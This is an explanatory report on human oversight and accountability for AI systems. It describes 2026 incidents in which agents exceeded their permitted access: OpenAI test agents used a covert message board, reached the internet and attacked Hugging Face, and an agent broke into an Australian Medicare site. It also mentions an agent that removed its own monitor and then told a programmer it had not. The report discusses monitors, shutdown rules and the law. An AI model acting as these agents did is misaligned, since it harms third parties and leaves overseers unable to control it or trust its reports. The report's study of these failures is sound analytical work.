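OpenAI had time to intervene before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but failed to stop them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

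The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the affected service and restarted its cybersecurity tests. The repair happened to erase the message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response had not known that the board existed or understood why communication between the agents mattered.

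Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another internal alert led to a proper investigation. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the following day.

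OpenAI had much of what an overseer needs. Some of its staff had relevant information, they had several weeks, and the on-call team evidently had the power to stop the evaluation. Stopping would have delayed some test results but endangered no one. OpenAI mainly lacked understanding. In July it dealt with a damaged service and stolen access but did not recognise what the agents' behaviour meant. The people who had seen the message board were apparently not the ones deciding whether to restart the tests, so knowledge and responsibility were separated, as with the engineer and the commander at the port.

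OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its public summary says they should have. The stronger wording is fair for 27 June, when staff had traced the alert to the agents and chose to continue. The May sighting is harder to judge, because it may have looked like one oddity among a great many test runs. OpenAI is the source for nearly all of this account, and in August it was still reviewing why its staff had responded as they did.

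### Fewer decisions and firmer limits

Organisations can give an overseer more time by asking for fewer decisions. In the invented example, a filter could let 900 routine proposals through and send the reviewer the 100 that look riskiest, leaving nearly five minutes for each. If those 100 include 15 of the 20 errors and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of those 15, the reviewer stops 12 errors and 8 get through, including 5 that no person saw. That is fewer than the 14 errors the weaker reviewer approved but more than the 4 the better reviewer approved, so the filter is useful only if reviewers could not keep up before.

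False alarms also fall from 49 to about 4, so most of the reviewer's rejections are now correct, and colleagues have more reason to respect them. However, 900 proposals take effect without a person looking at them. That may be acceptable for routine payments, but it is much harder to defend for lethal attacks.

For military systems, Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints when an operation reaches set escalation thresholds, along with auditable decision logs. They want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. In a missile attack, the risk is high and time is short, so the crew has to rely on earlier decisions about what the system may shoot at.

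Whether an overseer can really intervene also depends on how each decision is designed. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A military could ask officers to record their own judgement before the software shows its recommendation, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This takes longer, so it only works if officers have fewer decisions to make.

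Limits on a system's task, place and operating time do not require anyone to stay alert. But a limit protects people only if the system cannot get around it. OpenAI, for example, had meant to keep its agents off the internet, and is now building its test systems so that breaking into one part does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

Another advantage of time limits is that the agents stop if nobody acts. For example, a test could end after 24 hours unless a person renews it. That person would still have to look at more than the scores. An automatic ending also needs a safe stopping point, which is easy to provide for a test but much harder for a drone in flight.

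### Testing the overseer as well as the machine

Tests before deployment usually examine the software, but safety also depends on the person supervising it. Green proposes that government agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people the system might harm.

Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags and recording how many the staff notice. The manager in the hypothetical example could likewise plant known errors among the proposals and measure what share the reviewer catches. The test would have to take place at the normal pace and late in the shift, because a rested reviewer with only one proposal to check would do much better.

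Planted errors can only cover mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so the method suits narrow systems better than general-purpose agents, whose mistakes are harder to list. For agents, a company could at least rehearse the response by sending staff an alert about strange behaviour and seeing whether they recognise the problem, tell the right people and stop the run. A rehearsal like this at OpenAI might have revealed the gap between the people who saw the message board and the people who restarted the tests.

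### AI that watches AI

Developers also use AI systems to watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and alert a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. The monitoring system alerts researchers and security engineers when it finds misaligned or dangerous actions. OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

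For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to do so. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, but it may be too slow for later systems. OpenAI's long-term goal is to shut down the activity automatically in severe cases.

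Anthropic is also developing monitors that use interpretability research to examine what happens inside a model. These monitors are meant to catch problems that a model does not put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already uses some of them on models in service, but in December 2026 the interpretability team judged that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they can add to other safeguards, but they do not justify removing any.

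The same research also helps after an incident, when investigators often need to know what led a model to act. Lindsey writes that the team has invested heavily in such inquiries after recent cases in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A better explanation comes too late to stop the original harm, but it can help developers correct the model's training and give the people responsible for the model the understanding that tracing requires.

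Better monitoring mainly improves the overseer's information, and an automatic shutdown saves time, but neither guarantees that stopping is safe. OpenAI can halt a test on suspicion alone, because a false alarm only wastes computing time and causes some delay. If an air-defence battery shut itself down during a real attack, it would leave people undefended. Its crew would need another way to protect them, and enough recent practice to use it.

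## Who is accountable, and what do existing rules require?

When an AI system causes unintended harm, everyone involved may have an excuse: the developer did not foresee the system's action, the operator did not order it, and the overseer had no time to stop it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine because that person knew how it would behave and could control it. Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience weakens both conditions. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

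Unlike the machines Matthias wrote about, most of today's language models stop learning before release. The argument still applies because developers cannot predict everything these models will do.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots*, imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the military that this could happen. The commander did not choose the target, and the more independent the aircraft is, the less fair it seems to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

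### Deployer, commander, developer or state

Most replies to Matthias and Sparrow trace responsibility to an earlier decision. A tiger's owner cannot foresee whom it will bite, but is responsible for choosing to keep it. Similarly, an officer who releases a weapon knowing that it may attack the wrong people can be held responsible for taking that risk. This reply works well if the officer knew about the danger or could have found out. It is weaker if careful testing wrongly suggested that the weapon was safe, because the officer's decision was then reasonable even though it led to deaths.

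Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. They say the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make the weapon. In their view, people could tolerate an occasional death for which nobody is to blame, as they do when a well-built bridge collapses in a freak storm. Sparrow's argument rules this out. The two sides disagree more about what a just war requires than about how machines behave.

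Military commanders already answer for more than their own direct actions, including how they train and supervise their troops. A commander can question a soldier about a mistake, but a weapon's faults may be visible only to the company that built it, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible as well. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

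A state can also accept responsibility without anyone first identifying a guilty person. Under international law, the acts of a state's armed forces count as its own, even when soldiers exceed their orders. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability.

Together, these replies mostly close the gap for compensation, since a government or company can pay even if nobody deserves blame. They only narrow the gap for blame, because when several people each made a small and reasonable decision, the combined effect does not make any of them culpable.

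### Blaming the person nearest the machine

A gap in responsibility can also tempt people to blame someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a nominal overseer can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

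In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

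Vasquez bore some responsibility, because an attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, although federal investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency.

The reviewer with 28.8 seconds for each proposal is in a similar position. If one of the wrong proposals leads to the bombing of a family's home, the records will show who approved it but may not show who decided that one person should check 1,000 proposals a day. Naming an overseer improves accountability only if investigators also examine the people who set the workload.

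### The Medicare breach

Australia had to deal with these questions after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

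OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said that the agent had also read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

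| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the site, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the site |
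| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. The company then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government, and the government took nine more to inform the prime minister's office. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

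OpenAI caused most of the delay, and its choice of inbox for the disclosure added to it. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures were suited to attacks by malicious hackers and not to an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond the technical repair.

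OpenAI built the agent, gave it the task and let it run without the usual safeguards, so there is little doubt that the company is morally responsible. Its legal liability is much less clear. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said that unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it, might be a relevant offence. But a prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge. An agent can have neither in law because it has no legal personality, and OpenAI says that its models took "actions we did not intend".

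Australia's Criminal Code lets a court attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI had removed safeguards from both this agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would still be hard to show that poor safeguards amounted to tolerating hacking.

No Australian law seems to have required OpenAI to report the breach promptly either. Privacy rules on data breaches cover personal information, which the agent apparently did not take. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a duty for businesses to tell the government about ransomware payments within 72 hours. OpenAI, whose own agent did the hacking, faced no comparable deadline and took four weeks. Region (2026), an Australian news site, reports that the government had dropped plans for ten mandatory guardrails on AI in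 2025. One of them would have required human control or intervention in high-risk uses.

The breach changed the government's position. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. It also accepted 18 recommendations from the review, including one that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply when a company develops a model that does harm and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

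Such an offence would avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor could prove poor precautions without proving that anyone intended a break-in. It would also give legal force to the reply to Matthias, which is that responsibility can rest on earlier decisions. Courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable, and the answer may change with each new model. These are only plans for now, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

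### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed civilian rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff and banks use to assess borrowers. A provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
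- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

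These rules cover most of what an overseer needs, including a safe stop, which designers easily overlook. They are less convincing on automation bias, since knowing about a bias does not remove it. The Act also does not specify how much time a reviewer needs for each decision, although it requires oversight that is effective and suits the risk.

Article 14, the EU's most detailed description of human oversight, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone it after companies and regulators complained that the technical standards were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

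Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always consider, and defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is broader than the irrecoverable loss described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It would include losing reliable control for an hour and then regaining it, but not an agent that merely flatters its users.

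Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed that level. They must also make named parts of the company responsible for managing the risks. Depending on the harm, they have between two and 15 days to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the limit is five days after the company becomes aware of it. If that limit had applied in Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent its email.

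Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents, and by December it was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

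The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, since the agents attacked other organisations during internal tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant its July test to be isolated. If the exemption covers a test that does not stay isolated, the EU's rules will not apply at the stage where the most serious incidents so far have happened.

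The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An air force could therefore buy targeting software without the human oversight features that Article 14 requires, while a bank could not use software that lacked them to assess loans. If a police force adopted a military system for civilian work, the Act would cover that use.

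### California's rules for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

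Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither the Medicare breach nor the attack on Hugging Face caused death or bodily injury.

Developers must also report any case where a model deceives them to undermine their controls, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that removed its own monitor in October and then told a programmer it had not comes much closer to this description. OpenAI could argue that a small coding task did not make catastrophe more likely.

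The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law mainly gives officials information and does not require anyone to be able to stop a model. However, a company that promises this in its published plan can face a penalty for breaking that promise.

### Responsibility under the law of war

The law of war covers weapons before and during their use. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

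These reviews suit a gun or missile whose behaviour stays the same. They are harder to apply to a model that its supplier updates every few months, because an update can change its behaviour in ways the original review did not consider. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or method of warfare that needs a review.

The protocol requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties fall on people, so an officer cannot pass them to software. But "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time available, so a military that speeds up its operations may later argue that no further checks were feasible.

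Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the rule does not directly cover a commander whose weapon kills civilians without any human wrongdoing.

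Prosecutors would instead have to examine the commander's decision to use the weapon. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, but in the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who released an unpredictable weapon in a crowded city, knowing the danger, might be guilty. A commander who carelessly believed the manufacturer's claims would probably not be guilty, although the state could still have to pay compensation.

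### The Pentagon's directive and its AI strategy

The US Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. The revision kept the 2012 wording on "appropriate" human judgment and added no requirement for a person to be in the loop. Weapons must pass realistic tests, including against enemies who adapt. They must also complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

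A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons that could use lethal force, before formal development and again before deployment. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those protecting ships from missiles, are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement when there is an urgent military need. Much of the oversight in the directive therefore happens well before an attack.

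The directive leaves out two kinds of system that matter for loss of control. It does not require the senior review for decision-support software such as Maven. It also explicitly excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military agent that broke into a neutral country's computers.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It also called for AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

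The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, and faster purchasing need not mean careless use. But 30 days is very little time to discover how a new model behaves under deadlines or in groups. Hegseth's statement also reverses the fifth premise of the argument for oversight, that the gain in safety is worth the loss of speed. The strategy might be right if a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, but that would not make the models any more reliable.

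### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The strategy also directed the department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

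Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use AI for autonomous weapons or surveillance, although TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the department wanted Claude for both. Their main objection to Anthropic's limits was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. They also worried that a supplier might interfere during an operation. In this view, the limits themselves threatened the military's control.

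On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be labeled a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. The war with Iran began the next day, when Claude was still in use inside Maven. Anthropic sued in California and Washington.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position in the contract talks. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to *The Pentagon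 can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it forbade the wider campaign against Anthropic, which included telling military contractors to cut unrelated business with the company.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in September. It upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The central point, according to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the Pentagon is free not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The two decisions can both stand because the Washington case was separate and narrower, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Anthropic was considering its options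 after the ruling.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic probably knows more about its models' faults than the Pentagon does, which gives its warning weight. But a contract is an unreliable way to protect the public, because the company can change its terms and the military can choose a less demanding supplier. The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how a democracy fights, provided that the law it promises to follow sets real limits, but on autonomous weapons that law leaves much to the Pentagon's own judgement.

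### What each rule demands

The rules differ most in what they require after something goes wrong.

| Rule | Understanding | Intervention | Reporting | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Overseers can grasp the system's limits and spot faults | Overseers can override the system and stop it safely | A separate article requires reports of serious incidents | Fines on companies |
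| EU code of practice | Companies assess the risk of losing control | Companies reduce the risk or do not proceed | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's frontier law | Companies publish how they assess catastrophic risk | Only what a company promises in its plan | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
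| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests and trained operators | Human judgement over force, and limits on time and area | Internal review before development and deployment | None of its own |
| Law of war | Attackers verify targets as far as feasible | Attackers call off unlawful attacks | Commanders report breaches to their authorities | Compensation by states, prosecution of individuals |

The European and Californian rules require companies to report to regulators, but a victim may hear nothing until a regulator or the company chooses to tell them. Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its website far more urgently than the regulator in Brussels did. A duty to warn the victim directly would have helped it more than any of the reporting rules in the table, and complying would take a company little effort once it knew what its agent had done.

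The civilian rules place most of their penalties on companies, which reduces the danger that an overseer becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little control over. The law of war places more of the burden on individuals. That is fair to a commander who chose to take a risk, but much less fair to a junior officer who had seconds to check a target and no way to query the software.

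None of these rules clearly requires proof that a particular overseer can catch a system's errors. Article 14 comes closest because it requires effective oversight, but European standards bodies are still working out what that means in practice. Their standards could require companies to test reviewers with planted errors. If the standards require only a trained person and a stop button, a company could comply with a reviewer who misses most of the system's mistakes.

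## How did the concern reach the UN Security Council and defence summits?

Scientists and company executives called loss of control a global danger before diplomats did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI seven weeks later, and all three briefed the Council in September 2026.

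The Council has 15 members and is the UN body with the main responsibility for international peace and security. Its five permanent members, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, can each veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, such as adding a subject to the agenda. The presidency rotates every month, so a member that cares about AI can usually get a meeting on it, even if it has no hope of getting a resolution.

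### The first three meetings

Britain held the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. The British foreign secretary, Cleverly, called the meeting historic and expected immense gains from AI (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI and preferred to leave it to specialist forums.

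In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It recognised that serious risks might come from "unintended issues of control". The declaration was an early official acceptance of the researchers' concern, but it did not commit the signatories to particular safeguards.

The United States convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. The AI scientists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed the members. LeCun, then at Meta, had long argued that fears of AI escaping human control were exaggerated. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British ambassador, Kariuki, praised American leadership in AI governance, including the first General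 Assembly resolution on AI.

Nine months later, with Donald Trump back in office, the United States took a very different position. On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate that Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had described as the main event of the country's Council presidency. According to the official press summary, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the American representative said "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control".

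Speakers at that debate used "control" for several worries. Bengio was worried about AI systems that do not follow instructions, and said scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was mainly concerned with weapons, and asked for a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and for people to keep making every decision on nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister worried that AI leaves too little time for diplomacy. Yemen's vice-president feared an escalation that nobody could control if terrorists obtained the technology.

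Several African governments complained that they had never had any control over AI in the first place. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies. Russia also warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and lead to new conflicts.

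### Officers and speed

Defence officials came to the subject through their own work. In May 2026, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, officers spoke of decisions being made faster than people could follow. The American campaign in Iran had given them a vivid example that spring. They feared losing track of events, which can happen even when software does exactly what its owners want.

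Speed is also why armed forces buy these systems, so an officer can raise concerns about it at a summit and still request faster systems at home. The summit hosts speeches and private meetings but does not make rules, so officers can acknowledge the problem there without promising to slow down.

### A scientific panel for every government

In the UN General Assembly, unlike the Security Council, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. In 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

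The panel published a preliminary report a week before the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ressa summed up the findings at a United Nations briefing, saying that the pace of AI is not slowing, that power over it is concentrating, and that "control is not guaranteed". Bengio added that there was still no known technical guarantee that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws.

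The panel's members had to agree on every finding, so Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The need for agreement makes the report more useful to diplomats as evidence, because a government can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few alarmed scientists. It also makes the panel slow for such a fast-moving subject. The report's figures ran only to May, when the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of 2,500 questions, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with the help of tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

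The panel deliberately makes no policy recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to check new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise its work and pollute the evidence. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing. The states in the Global Dialogue are left to choose policy, but *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that governments and companies disagree on the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

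The day after the Dialogue closed, OpenAI's agents began exchanging the messages that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, as world leaders were gathering in New York, the panel published a brief about the incident. Until then, the panel's strongest evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown had come from laboratories.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres had already named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality. France used its Council presidency to convene a ministerial briefing, the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI,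 including loss of human control.

To explain why this was the Council's business, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cyber, biological and chemical fields. This argument is about people misusing AI, which fits the Council's usual work on weapons and terrorism much better than a company losing track of its own agents does. The meeting itself, however, was largely about loss of control.

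Bengio, who spoke first, said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had recently taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He listed three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to hurry, because the race "is the product of choices". The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio believed they could, but that governments should not count on them to do so.

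Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both also spoke about the benefits. Amodei described a molecular mechanism that Anthropic had discovered and that might be useful in gene therapy. The fourth speaker was Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim in July. Their requests, drawn from Bengio's speech and from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped most on incidents:

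| Speaker | Safety of new systems | Reporting of incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences and compulsory liability insurance |
| Altman | Companies build only what they can strongly show to be alignable, monitorable and safe | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats |
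| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter to global security | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Stronger global standards for monitoring | Compulsory sharing of agents' full records | More use of open-source AI |

Bengio's condition that a system be "safe to train" matters because the July attack happened during a test, so a licence required only before public release would have come too late. But he had said in July that no technical guarantee of obedience exists. If a regulator demanded one, no developer of the most capable systems could get a licence, and the rule would in effect halt their development. Regulators in medicine and aviation, which Bengio offered as models, accept evidence that a risk is low enough. AI regulators would have to decide how low is enough, and the tests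 they would rely on are still poor.

Altman's standard is worded much like Bengio's, but leaves open who judges the evidence. This matters because OpenAI had run its July test without the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and had taken at least four weeks to report the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister, also in New York, revealed that breach on the same day that Altman asked for rapid reporting.

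Delangue disagreed most with the others about where the danger lies. Delangue sees the greatest risk in an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for making the most capable models widely available, because attackers would have them too and nobody can recall a downloaded model.

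### Who gains from the warnings?

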